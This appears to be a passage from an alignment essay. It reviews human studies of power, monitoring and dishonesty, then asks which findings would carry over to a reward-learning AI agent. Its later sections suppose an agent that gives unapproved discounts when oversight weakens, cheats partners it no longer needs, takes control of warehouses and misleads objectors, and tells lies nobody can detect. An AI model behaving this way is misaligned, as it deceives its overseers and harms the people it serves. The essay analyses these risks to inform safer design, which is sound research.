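People can't be copied, so the staged test for drift won't work on them. But researchers can give power to randomly chosen people, or find cases where chance or the law gave some people money or immunity, and compare those who got it with those who didn't. This can show that new options changed behaviour. To show that they changed values, researchers would also have to apply the test that separated Ana from Carla, by withdrawing the new options and correcting any new beliefs. Almost none of the studies below did this.

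### Supervisors who could cut pay

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis published *Does Power Corrupt?*, an experiment in which 28 business students supervised workers from a distance on a simulated task. Half could give raises, deduct pay and transfer workers, while the other half could only persuade them. MacLellan (2013) recounts Kipnis's results in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. The supervisors with formal powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts, or 16%. The others, who had no other means, used persuasion every time.

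Supervisors with formal powers rated their workers lower than supervisors without them did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. Only 35% wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke afterwards, compared with 79% of the supervisors without powers. Supervisors without powers were also almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation.

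Much of this looks like a change in beliefs. A supervisor who has just threatened to cut a worker's pay has reason to think that the worker's subsequent effort comes from the threat rather than from the worker's own motivation. Not wanting to have coffee with the worker is closer to a change in what the supervisor wants, but it could follow from the same belief. Kipnis's results don't show whether the supervisor's low opinion of the worker would have lasted after the supervisor lost the power to cut pay.

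With about 14 people in each group, the difference over coffee is roughly six people. MacLellan looked for a published replication and asked several experts in the field, but found none. His own small pilot didn't reproduce the main result. Supervisors with formal powers used power in one of 16 attempts to lead, and those without tried to use it in one of 12. The pilot is too small to overturn the original result, but this famous finding still depends on a single small experiment from 1972.

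### Power as the removal of brakes

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) proposed an explanation that many later studies have used. People with power have more freedom and more rewards within reach, so they pay attention to what they could gain and act on it. People without power face more threats and punishments, so they watch others carefully and hold back. The theory predicts that gaining power makes people more cheerful, more alert to rewards, quicker to rely on automatic judgements and less inhibited.

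Power can change how people behave without changing their values. If a man has always wanted to interrupt in meetings and starts doing so when he becomes the boss, his colleagues see a new habit even though his desire hasn't changed. Power could still change his values later, because he would now experience the results of interrupting.

Much of the evidence comes from priming experiments, in which researchers make people think about power without giving them any. Typically, a participant recalls or imagines a time when she had power over somebody, then does an apparently unrelated task. In one experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, participants drew a letter E on their foreheads. Those who had been thinking about having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to anybody facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things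 from another person's perspective.

Participants in such experiments may guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. They also usually have little or nothing to gain or lose, and remembering power may not feel like having it. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) concludes that power usually produces a sense of entitlement but that its consequences aren't always bad. MacLellan describes contrary evidence on attention from an experiment by Overbeck and Park, in which people who played professors remembered more of an email exchange than people who played students, perhaps because they felt more responsible for it.

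In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that "power posing", or holding an expansive posture for a couple of minutes, raised people's testosterone, lowered their levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and made them more willing to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with a much larger group. Their participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and gambling didn't change. Carney later said publicly that she no longer believed the effect was real. The failed replication is a good reason to distrust claims based on posture, but it has little bearing on how people use actual authority over others.

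### Real followers and real money

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports the best experiment on actual authority. The experiment also varied the leader's range of choices, which makes it unusually relevant to an agent whose options expand.

For their first study, they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and picked 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide real money with followers sitting in the same room. A leader could accept a default split, choose a more equal one, or take more for himself. Some leaders also had a fourth option that paid them far more. Taking more always wasted money, because every 5 points the leader gained cost the followers 6 points in total. Bendahan and colleagues estimated how likely a leader was to take more than the default:

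| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

One extra option had about the same effect as two extra followers. Each leader made only one decision, so none could have learned from the results of an earlier one, and this study therefore can't show reward-driven drift. The leaders already had their values, and the situation affected how they acted on them.

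The second study followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before anybody knew who would lead, the students said which split a responsible leader should choose. About 81% named the default, 16% the more equal split and 3% the selfish one. The researchers told everyone the result. All the leaders then played five rounds with one follower and three options. After that, 72 of them, chosen at random, got two more followers for the next five rounds and a fourth option for the last five. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

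Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't choose the selfish split. Of the leaders who said this, 47% of those whose power stayed the same (44 of 94) never took more than the default in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power (13 of 67). The estimated chance of making a selfish choice in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39% for leaders who gained power. It stayed between 13% and 15% for leaders whose power stayed the same.

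Random assignment makes this strong evidence that power changed the leaders' behaviour. Whether it changed their values is harder to say. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction with a simple model:

*U*(*x*) = *L* + *lx* − *φ*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the leader's starting pay, *x* is how far he shifts the split in his own favour, and *l* is what he gains from each unit of shift. The group considers any shift up to *n* acceptable. Beyond *n*, each further unit causes him discomfort, *φ*, which depends on his power, *p*. He goes beyond *n* only if *l* is greater than *φ*. Bendahan and colleagues assume that power reduces *φ*, so breaking the same rule bothers a powerful leader less.

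If power does reduce *φ*, something in the leader has changed, at least for as long as he has the power. But the researchers never measured *φ*, and the payoffs allow other explanations. These were the payments in the second study, in points:

| Choice | Leader gets | Each follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 |
| Selfish, with one follower | 150 | 10 |
| Selfish, with three followers | 150 | 50 |
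| Very selfish, with three followers | 250 | 10 |

The selfish choice left a single follower with 10 points, but when there were three followers it left each with 50. A leader unwilling to leave someone with almost nothing might therefore take the extra 50 points once the loss was spread across three people, even if he cared about his followers as much as before.

The fourth option could also have tempted people whose values stayed the same. In the model, discomfort grows steadily with the amount taken, so a bigger prize wouldn't tempt anyone who had refused a smaller one. But if going back on what he said caused a leader discomfort equal to losing 80 points, however much he took, he would turn down a gain of 50 and accept a gain of 150. This would fit the results, because the clearest rise in selfish choices came when the fourth option appeared. The rise after the extra followers arrived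 was weaker and could have been due to chance.

It would have helped to add a fourth stage in which the leaders went back to one follower and three options. Leaders who returned to their earlier choices would have resembled Ana, while those who kept taking more would have looked more like Carla. The experiment also took place in one laboratory session, which is very little time for anybody's values to change.

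### Whose behaviour changes most

If power only lets people act on wishes they already have, it should increase selfish behavior mainly in people who were already selfish. Some studies find this. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) used a questionnaire to identify people who tend to look after others' needs and those who tend to keep track of what they are owed. As MacLellan describes it, participants then divided work between themselves and people who weren't there. Those who kept track gave more of the work to the absent people, while those who looked after others gave more of it to themselves. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that people who gained power behaved more selfishly if being moral wasn't an important part of how they saw themselves.

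In both studies, people already differed before they gained power, so power seems to have revealed values they already had. Bendahan and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. The researchers had measured the leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier, and tested their selfishness in a separate game. Honest leaders started out less selfish, but their selfish choices increased about as much as everyone else's when they gained power. The leaders who had been selfish in the other game didn't respond noticeably more to power either.

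This counts against the idea that power simply reveals character, though not decisively. The study had 168 leaders, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between honest and dishonest people. A questionnaire about honesty also may not capture how people behave when a stranger's money is at stake.

Gaining power increased selfish choices in leaders with high and low testosterone, but the effect was more than twice as large in those with high levels. The researchers measured testosterone in saliva rather than changing it, so something else that goes with high testosterone might be responsible.

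Mead (2018) studied whether the link exists because power makes such people more narcissistic, particularly more inclined to feel entitled and to exploit others. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which researchers told 206 people that they had achieved the best score on a leadership test. They told half of them that they would be the boss of a group task and control the rewards, and the other half that everybody would have equal control. The participants then filled in a standard narcissism questionnaire. Among people with high testosterone, those who expected to be the boss scored higher on entitlement and exploitation.

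A personality questionnaire measures values more directly than a single decision about money does. But these people answered it just after being promoted, so their answers may reflect a temporary feeling of entitlement rather than a lasting change in character. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the same questions again after the bosses had gone back to being ordinary members of the group.

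The management researcher Foulk describes an experiment that came closer to doing this. It took place in people's real jobs and compared days on which the researchers had made them feel powerful with control days. On the powerful days, participants reported more abusive behaviour towards their co-workers and also felt that others had been ruder to them. The same person behaved differently from one day to the next, so at least part of the effect came and went with the feeling of power and wasn't drift. Comparing the two kinds of day wouldn't have shown whether participants also became slightly more abusive overall during the study. They were also reporting on themselves, and may have noticed their own rudeness more on some days.

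The kind of power matters as well. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) reports on three studies of people working in organisations in Poland and the United States. People with power over others were more inclined to be aggressive and exploitative, but people with more control over their own lives were less so. High positions usually bring both kinds of power, and Aleksandra Cichocka and Aleksandra Cislak, who led the research, found that holding one was linked to both tendencies. But these were associations, and aggressive people may simply be more likely to seek power over others.

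Most evidence about people who already hold power has the same problem. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* mentions a German study in which 76 inmates convicted of serious white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers who weren't in prison. Their careers may have made them narcissistic, or narcissism may have helped them get those jobs and later led to their imprisonment.

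### Money without authority

Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who gets rich. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and colleagues linked records from several Swedish lotteries to government data on the players. They compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts, so any later difference between large groups must come from the money.

Winners earned a little less from work than they otherwise would have, starting soon after the win and continuing for years. In a survey more than a decade later, winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, though the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller. The drop in earnings fits Ana's case. People who had always wanted some more free time could now afford it, so the drop doesn't imply that they became lazier.

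In a 2023 paper on crime, the same researchers found no clear effect of winning on a player's chance of a criminal conviction. Poorer people are convicted more often than richer people, but the study could rule out an effect of money even a fifth as large as that difference would suggest. Conviction data leave out anything the police don't discover, so winners could have cheated in small ways unnoticed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that money generally makes people lawless.

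The best-known claim that wealthier people behave worse comes from Paul Piff and colleagues (2012). In two of their seven studies, both of traffic in California, drivers of expensive cars more often cut off other drivers and failed to stop for pedestrians. In other studies, people who were upper-class, or whom the researchers had led to feel upper-class, were more likely to lie, cheat, or take sweets that would otherwise go to children.

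Later work has mostly contradicted these findings. Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2015) used large representative surveys and found that people of higher social class were, if anything, more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. Minah Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated the two traffic studies and didn't find the effect.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) tested honesty without relying on people's own reports. They deliberately delivered envelopes to the wrong homes in a Dutch city, choosing rich and poor households at random. Some of the envelopes visibly contained cash. Rich households returned the envelopes much more often than poor ones. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers argued that this didn't mean the rich households had better values. After accounting for the strain of living in poverty and for how much more a small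 sum matters to a poor family, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about other people.

That conclusion depends on the researchers' model of why people return letters, but it shows how easily a difference in circumstances can be mistaken for a difference in character. Piff's and Andreoni's teams both compared people who were already rich with people who weren't, so neither study could show how becoming rich changes a person. The lottery studies can, but a lottery prize doesn't come with staff to command or protection from the police, so they don't show what would happen to someone who gained wealth and power together.

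### Diplomats who never had to pay

For years, diplomatic immunity allowed diplomats at the United Nations in New York to park illegally without paying the fines. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used parking ticket records to study what officials do when they face no penalty for breaking a rule. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million.

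Fines aren't the only thing that stops people from parking illegally, because diplomats who could ignore them still differed widely in how often they did it. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each a year and Egypt's averaged 141, while those from Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries had none. Diplomats from countries rated more corrupt on an index generally had more tickets. After allowing for the number of diplomats, a change from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer tickets.

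The pattern is loose, as Kuwait scored fairly well on the index. But Fisman and Miguel found that it held when they controlled for national income, region and officials' pay. It also held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, when the diplomats were probably not working. They found little sign that home governments punished offenders. Newspapers rarely covered the subject, and diplomats who collected tickets early in their postings didn't leave any sooner.

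So immunity revealed differences that diplomats had brought with them. Some behaved as though the fines still applied, although they could have ignored them without penalty. It is less clear whether they were following their own values or their colleagues' habits, because a Norwegian diplomat, for example, works mostly with other Norwegians.

Tickets also increased the longer a diplomat stayed in New York. Of the study's findings, this one most resembles drift, but its numbers are the least clear. Fisman and Miguel write that tickets increased by 8.4% with each additional month, which would multiply a diplomat's tickets by about 2.6 over a year. Their table, however, labels the variable as the logarithm of months. If the label is right, the same figure means that tickets rise by only about 6% each time the length of stay doubles.

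The increase was proportionally largest among diplomats from countries with little corruption, although they started from very few tickets. Fisman and Miguel suggest that living without enforcement partly weakened the standards these diplomats had brought from home. However, the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat with their own earlier record, which matters because diplomats who stay in New York for a long time may differ from those who leave quickly.

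Even if individual diplomats did change, their values may not have. Fisman and Miguel think new arrivals may not know how much they can get away with until they ignore a few tickets or hear that colleagues ignore theirs. A diplomat who always wanted to park outside a restaurant may start doing so because she has learned that nobody will make her pay, which is a change in her beliefs about consequences. Her ticket record would look the same if she had instead stopped feeling embarrassed about blocking a driveway, which is closer to value drift.

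In October 2002, the city gained the right to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98%, from an average of 0.9 per diplomat per month to 0.02. Diplomats from the worst-scoring countries now had almost none.

The crackdown took the new option away, but it doesn't show who still wanted to park illegally, because the penalty was strong enough to stop nearly everyone. In the same way, if the city banned taxis, Ana and Carla would both stop taking them. A better test would have looked at whether diplomats who had parked free for years had also become more careless about rules that the crackdown didn't touch. Fisman and Miguel raise the opposite possibility, that people who get used to obeying a rule might keep obeying it after enforcement ends, but they had no way to check.

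### Callers who might be checked

Diplomats went from no enforcement to a great deal, while *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied smaller changes in a workplace. Employees of an American telemarketing company phoned people to ask for donations to a non-profit. They earned more when people promised to give, so they had a reason to report promises that nobody had made. The company called back some of the supposed donors to check, and the researchers varied how many false reports it appeared to be catching. The study covered 768 employees, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

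Economists often assume that employees are "rational cheaters", who cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose, as the shop agent did with its unapproved discounts. A significant share of the callers behaved that way and cheated more when the company seemed to catch less cheating. But a substantial share didn't respond to the change at all. Employees who thought the company treated its workers badly were more likely to take advantage of the change.

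A caller who cheats more as soon as checking seems to drop, and less when it seems to rise, is responding to the chance of being caught. Her values may have been the same throughout, and the weaker monitoring revealed them. The callers who carried on as before apparently had some other reason to be honest, hadn't noticed the change, or didn't think the extra money was worth the trouble. The experiment also doesn't show what years of weak monitoring would do to them. An honest caller who watched her colleagues earn more by cheating might resist for a month but start cheating after a year.

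### Small lies, repeated

In an experiment by Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016), people's options stayed the same, but they had many chances to lie. Participants estimated how much money was in pictured jars of pennies, and in some conditions they could gain by giving a wrong estimate. When lying benefited the participants themselves, their lies grew over the session, according to the summary in *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*.

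The researchers also scanned participants' brains. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, fell as people kept telling self-serving lies, and a larger fall from one trial to the next predicted a bigger increase in dishonesty on the trial after that. Garrett and colleagues think people get used to the bad feeling that comes with lying. In Bendahan and colleagues' model, this would be a fall in *φ* caused by repetition, without any increase in power.

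If that's right, it is closer to a change in values than anything in the parking or call-centre studies, because the act comes to feel less bad to the person doing it. But amygdala activity isn't a direct measure of guilt, and it might have fallen because participants stopped worrying about getting caught once several lies had passed without comment. A feeling that fades during one session may also return the next day.

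Dishonesty doesn't always escalate, either. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports an experiment in which it seemed, if anything, to decline over time. This is weak evidence, because the researchers noticed the trend while exploring their data. They suggest that the payment rules might explain why their result differs from Garrett's. Garrett's participants were paid for one random trial, while theirs were paid for every correct trial and may have got used to the reward, making it less tempting to cheat for.

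Repetition may also change what people say they believe. People in a laboratory experiment adjusted their moral principles to fit their situation and actions just as much as they adjusted their actions to fit their principles, according to *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, a 2012 paper by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval quoted in the forum post *Notes on the Psychology of Power*. The participants may have sincerely changed their minds, or they may have been looking for an excuse. Bendahan and colleagues asked their students what a responsible leader should do before the game began, but didn't ask again afterwards. Some of the leaders who spent the last five rounds taking 250 points might have given a different answer by then.

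## Which findings about people should carry over to an artificial learner?

A finding about people should carry over to the shop agent only if its cause in people would also affect the agent. Diplomats in New York parked illegally while nobody could make them pay the fines. The lack of enforcement is one likely cause, and the agent would respond to it too. Some diplomats may also have enjoyed ignoring a rule that everyone else had to obey, but that enjoyment requires a concern with rank, which the agent would lack unless its makers gave it one.

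We can sort the findings by imagining a person who can still learn from reward but has no social drives, the innate rewards that depend on other people's feelings or opinions. A finding should carry over if the behaviour would probably still appear in that person. The table applies this test to an agent whose reward function counts only satisfied customers and reprimands. Judgements marked "inference" in the last column follow from the agent's design rather than from a published source, and the others rest on Byrnes's theory of human social drives.

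| Finding in people | Without social drives? | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules more when a penalty is less likely | Likely | The expected value of breaking the rule rises | Inference |
| Repeating what has paid | Likely | Reward raises the value of whatever led to it | Inference |
| Less regard for people whose help one no longer needs | Likely | Their goodwill brings less future reward | Inference |
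| Bad judgement among flatterers | Likely | Dependants distort the agent's feedback, whether or not it enjoys praise | Inference, partly from Byrnes |
| Seeking status | Unlikely | Needs a reward for other people's admiration | Byrnes |
| Dominance and its hormones | Unlikely | Needs a reward for being feared or ranking above others, and something like testosterone to adjust it | Byrnes on the drive, inference on hormones |
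| Entitlement | Unlikely | Seems to need a concern with what one deserves compared with others | Inference |
| Spite | Unlikely | Needs a reward for an enemy's suffering | Byrnes |
| Shame before others | Unlikely | Needs a penalty for other people's disapproval | Byrnes |
| Disinhibition | Uncertain | Could be a lower expected penalty, or the loss of a brake the agent never had | Inference |
| Emotional habituation | Uncertain | Learned expectations can fade, but a fixed penalty need not | Inference |
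| Satiety | Uncertain | The agent's wants have a limit only if its reward function or its work sets one | Inference |

"Unlikely" here means that the agent would lack the human motive. It might still do the same thing for another reason. For example, it might ruin a competitor to win its customers rather than out of spite.

### What learning alone can produce

The finding that people cheat more when a penalty is less likely is the safest to carry over, because whether an unapproved discount was worth the risk didn't depend on feelings about the overseer. How much more an agent would cheat is much less certain. Many telemarketing callers stayed as honest as before when their employer seemed to catch less cheating. If pride or shame held them back, an agent without social drives would lack that restraint, and studies of people would underestimate how much it would cheat.

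We need little evidence from human studies to expect an artificial learner to repeat actions that were rewarded, since that is what reinforcement learning does. Human studies mainly add evidence about how far this habit spreads to other actions. They are a weak guide there, because the spread depends on which actions a learner represents as similar, and an artificial learner may represent them differently from people.

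The agent might treat people worse once it needed them less, even if its values stayed the same. Suppose a supplier's goodwill is worth 2 to the agent at every future step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that goodwill is worth 18 in total, so the agent wouldn't cheat the supplier to gain 12 today. If the agent then buys its own warehouse and the goodwill adds only 1 per step, the total falls to 9, and the agent would gain more from cheating than it would lose.

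A popular summary of research on power in LMU Magazine (2026) attributes the same behaviour to entitlement, saying that powerful people cooperate less because they think they are too special to work with those beneath them. Both explanations could be true of people, but only the arithmetic would apply to the agent.

Byrnes argues that an ideal planner could get any selfish advantage people get from wanting approval, at least as well as they do, by acting as if it wanted approval when that was useful and stopping when it wasn't. Years of courtesy from an agent that depended on its customers would therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat them once it no longer did.

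Flattery is more complicated, because two processes surround a powerful person with flatterers. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes suggests that powerful people choose flattering company because they enjoy it, and that their subordinates want to please important people. He considers himself frank and independent-minded, but says he has felt an unusually strong pull to impress famous people he admires when he has met them.

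The agent wouldn't enjoy flattery unless its makers built it to like approval, but its employees would still have reasons to please it, including their wages. Suppose the agent asks them to rate two plans, one worth 6 and the other 2, and they give every plan an 8. If the agent gives their ratings and the actual results equal weight, it values the plans at 7 and 5, so the difference between them shrinks from 4 to 2. An agent that understood why people flatter could discount their ratings, provided it had another way to find out how its plans were doing.

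### Is corruption by power an evolved trait?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that power corrupts people because evolution made them that way. In his account, ancestors who used power to take more wives and feed their own children better left more descendants. But a man who announced this plan would have won few supporters, and people aren't perfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favoured young men who sincerely believed that the old rulers were corrupt and that the tribe needed new ones.

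After such a man wins, he discovers that he enjoys power. Keeping it and giving his family a larger share seem right to him. He had never planned this, because the brain circuit that makes power pleasant, though present from birth, had nothing to respond to until he had power.

Yudkowsky thinks he once felt this circuit switch on. While writing about his experience with a reporter who had published a hostile article about him, he realised that he could tell only his side and make the reporter look bad, and that nobody would challenge him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure comparable to making a discovery. He recognised it as the temptation of power and sat still for a few minutes until it passed. He thinks people can resist the temptation, and gives George Washington as an example.

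If Yudkowsky is right, much human corruption shouldn't carry over to an artificial agent, since nobody would have selected it for leaving descendants. But one man's memory and a plausible story about early tribes are weak evidence. Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal, and that other adults stop anyone from rising too far above the rest. One critic points out that Hitler and Stalin don't fit the story well, because they had almost unlimited power and seem to have used it to get more power and hurt supposed enemies, rather than to live in luxury.

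More importantly, an artificial agent can seek power as people do, but for different reasons. One commenter distinguished power over other people from the power to get things done. Wanting the first may need an evolutionary explanation, but any agent with goals has a reason to want the second, as Carlsmith and the power-seeking theorems also suggest. For example, an agent that wanted to deliver orders faster could take control of a town's warehouses, refuse to give them back and mislead anyone who objected.

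The same commenter suggested that petty officials may abuse their positions partly out of boredom. Animals that like to explore also like to see what they can get away with, and this doesn't require a special drive for power. Byrnes expects the makers of a brain-like agent to include a curiosity drive, and an agent rewarded for novelty might try out a new power simply because it had never used it.

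These explanations predict different behavior. An agent that wanted power only to deliver orders would give it up if it found a faster way to deliver them. The revolutionary would keep his power because he now enjoys it for itself. He would also have passed any interview before he took office, even if he had answered every question honestly.

That last feature could carry over even if the evolved circuit doesn't. A reward function can contain a reward that is never triggered in training, such as one for beating a rival who exists there only as a fixed sales figure. The agent would have learned no desire to harm rivals, and developers who inspected its values would find none. The desire could form after release, when the agent first harmed a real competitor and was rewarded for it. To look for this problem, developers would have to study what the reward function could reward, as well as what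 the agent currently wants.

### Findings that could go either way

Disinhibition should carry over if it involves only expecting fewer penalties, but it might also involve the lifting of a more general restraint, such as stress. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* lists laboratory findings that powerful people break social norms more and can lie fluently without mental or physical signs of stress. If power makes people worse by removing their stress, that effect might not carry over, because the agent would never have felt any. It would lie calmly from the start, and gaining power would not change that.

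Whether habituation carries over depends on where the bad feeling comes from. In Garrett's experiment, people told larger lies as their brains responded less to lying. An agent's learned expectation of being reprimanded would fade in a similar way as its lies went unnoticed. But if the reward function subtracted 30 every time the agent believed it was lying, the penalty would be as large for the hundredth lie as for the first. Human emotions may weaken with repetition because of how nerve cells work, and the agent's makers would not need to copy that.

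The agent could behave worse than people because it lacks satiety. Food stops rewarding a person when she is full, and Swedish lottery winners worked slightly less after winning. The shop agent gets a reward of 10 for every satisfied customer, including the millionth, so its reward function gives it no reason to stop expanding.

The makers could limit the reward, for example by giving points for only the first 50 customers each day. That would weaken the agent's desire to grow but wouldn't remove it, because an agent that wants only a fixed amount can still want more resources to make sure of getting it. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of earning the full 500 points and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected reward is 475 points, and a spare warehouse that raises the chance to 99% would increase that to 495.

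### Would the agent pick up sympathy anyway?

The lower half of the table is based on the assumption that an agent doesn't acquire social drives unless somebody builds them in. In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued instead that empathy, in the sense of feeling other people's emotions as if they were one's own, could arise by itself when a brain learns to predict reward, and so did not have to evolve for its social benefits. Seeing somebody else burn her hand resembles burning one's own, so a learner that dreads being burned might also come to dread seeing others burned.

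Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things. For example, people can have quite different opinions of tofu and feta. If other people's burns never brought the agent any penalty, its dislike of those burns would fade through extinction.

The argument about learning supports Byrnes's view, at least for an agent that keeps learning and can tell its own injuries from other people's. Millidge's effect could last longer if the agent rarely saw anyone hurt or stopped updating its values early.

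### Giving the agent human-like drives

The makers could decide to give the agent social drives on purpose. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness to innate drives in the Steering Subsystem. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the rewards from one proposed brain circuit into four kinds, depending on whether a person sees somebody as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that somebody is thinking about her:

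| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I like it when they are happy and dislike it when they suffer | Approval Reward: I like it when they think well of me and dislike it when they don't |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I like it when they suffer | Provocation Reward: I like picking fights with them |

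Byrnes thinks certain neurons record whether somebody is a friend or an enemy, but nobody has found them. He is trying to explain familiar behaviour using what scientists know about the brain, and nobody has tested his theory in a machine.

Byrnes would leave out the bottom row by permanently fixing the agent's setting at "friend". He doesn't think the agent would need spite to stand up to bullies, since it could do so out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that people may understand another person's emotion partly by briefly feeling it. If so, an agent that could never feel spite might misread spiteful people, and its sympathy might not work properly.

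Byrnes treats the desire for dominance separately. *Social status part 2/2* proposes an innate "drive to feel feared" that varies widely between people and pushes some of them to take charge. He sees no use for this drive in an artificial agent.

Sympathy Reward can operate when nobody is watching, because in Byrnes's account a thought is enough to trigger it. He gives the example of someone who sees a large spider and closes her eyes. She doesn't feel better, because her brain keeps issuing the penalty as long as she believes the spider is there. Similarly, just hearing about a friend's suffering can hurt. If the reward function responded only to what the agent could see, the agent would gradually learn that suffering out of sight doesn't matter.

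An agent with Sympathy Reward that is hurt by someone's suffering can stop the hurt by helping the person or by avoiding sympathy. Byrnes says that people avoid sympathy by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or hardly a person, or persuading themselves that she is fine. He also thinks sympathy grows with how important the other person seems. Power could therefore be dangerous even in an agent with good drives, because if it no longer needed anyone, everyone might come to seem unimportant, and its sympathy would weaken just as its ability to do harm increased.

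Very strong sympathy would be dangerous too. By itself, it gives an agent a reason to make people feel good whether or not they consent. Byrnes imagines a powerful agent strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because someone who wants other people's approval usually respects those people's wishes.

Approval Reward makes people want credit and admiration, and fear blame. It also makes them follow the norms of people they admire, which explains why a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. The reward usually doesn't require anyone else to be present. A person wearing jeans her friends like can briefly imagine them seeing her and get a small reward. Byrnes calls the result pride, and guesses that some people imagine approval in this way 10,000 times a day.

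Several of the human findings that the table rates unlikely to carry over would apply to an agent with this drive. An agent with Approval Reward could seek status, feel something like shame and surround itself with flatterers because it enjoyed them. Byrnes accepts that, to some extent, the good effects come with the bad ones. He thinks the makers, unlike parents of teenagers, could at least choose whom the agent admires, by using software that recognises particular people.

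In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes challenges the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better. Byrnes's account doesn't require such mechanisms, only an innate wish for approval and a society that supplies the norms. But if culture contributes even more to norm-following than he supposes, building that wish into an agent would give its makers less of what they want, and the people who taught the agent would matter more.

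### Getting caught, or taking pride

Whether Approval Reward would restrain a very powerful agent depends on whether it still works when nobody could ever catch the agent. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes thought that people usually feel some reluctance to break rules even when they can't be caught, at least for a while. Somebody sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious even though they know it can't get out. Similarly, breaking a rule in secret can feel bad because it resembles earlier occasions when somebody found out.

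*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, both of whom represent Byrnes's own views. The pessimist begins by arguing that a powerful enough agent with a desire to be admired would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

The pessimist thinks honesty is no safer. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures somebody catching him and feels ashamed, but he pictures this only because it could happen. A much more capable agent could find lies that nobody could detect, so it would never picture being caught. On this view, Approval Reward keeps people honest because they have roughly equal power and can shame one another.

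The optimist replies that people also care about approval they can never receive. For example, someone may want to act in a way that a cartoon character would admire. The character doesn't exist, so she can't brainwash it into approving of her and has to behave that way instead. The pessimist objects that some people write stories in which their favourite character praises them, but the optimist dismisses this as rare.

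The pessimist then argues that pride might last for a while but would need real approval and disapproval to sustain it. People can go badly wrong when they are isolated or when nobody can check their power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, the former leader of Singapore, who had great power for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. But he didn't have absolute power, historians could dispute how humble he was, and one leader isn't enough evidence to decide the question either way.

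The shop example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose an unapproved discount earns the agent 10 points, and imagining the owner's disapproval deducts 30. If the deduction is a learned expectation that shrinks by a tenth each time a discount goes unnoticed, it falls below 10 after eleven discounts, and the agent starts giving them freely. If the deduction is instead a penalty that the reward function applies whenever the agent has that thought, it stays at 30 however powerful the agent becomes.

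The optimist hopes the makers can build the second kind of agent, perhaps by adjusting whatever makes people need occasional reminders. The pessimist doubts it, because something has to recognise cheating, and Byrnes's dilemma about updating gut reactions applies to whatever does so.

The optimist's best argument comes from Byrnes's account of his own honesty. He worries about somebody catching him in a lie even when that person wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he is right, disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him, although he knows they will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should bother him more than the lie. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that failing at this troubles him even in private.

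Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they need a particular setup to arise. He favours one in which an agent's dislike of confusion grows into pride in being truthful. He compares this to a man who loves the taste of wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and ends up proud of his expertise. Another man might take up wine only because his friends admire people who know about it. Byrnes trusts the first kind of pride more, because the second man could satisfy his friends by pretending.

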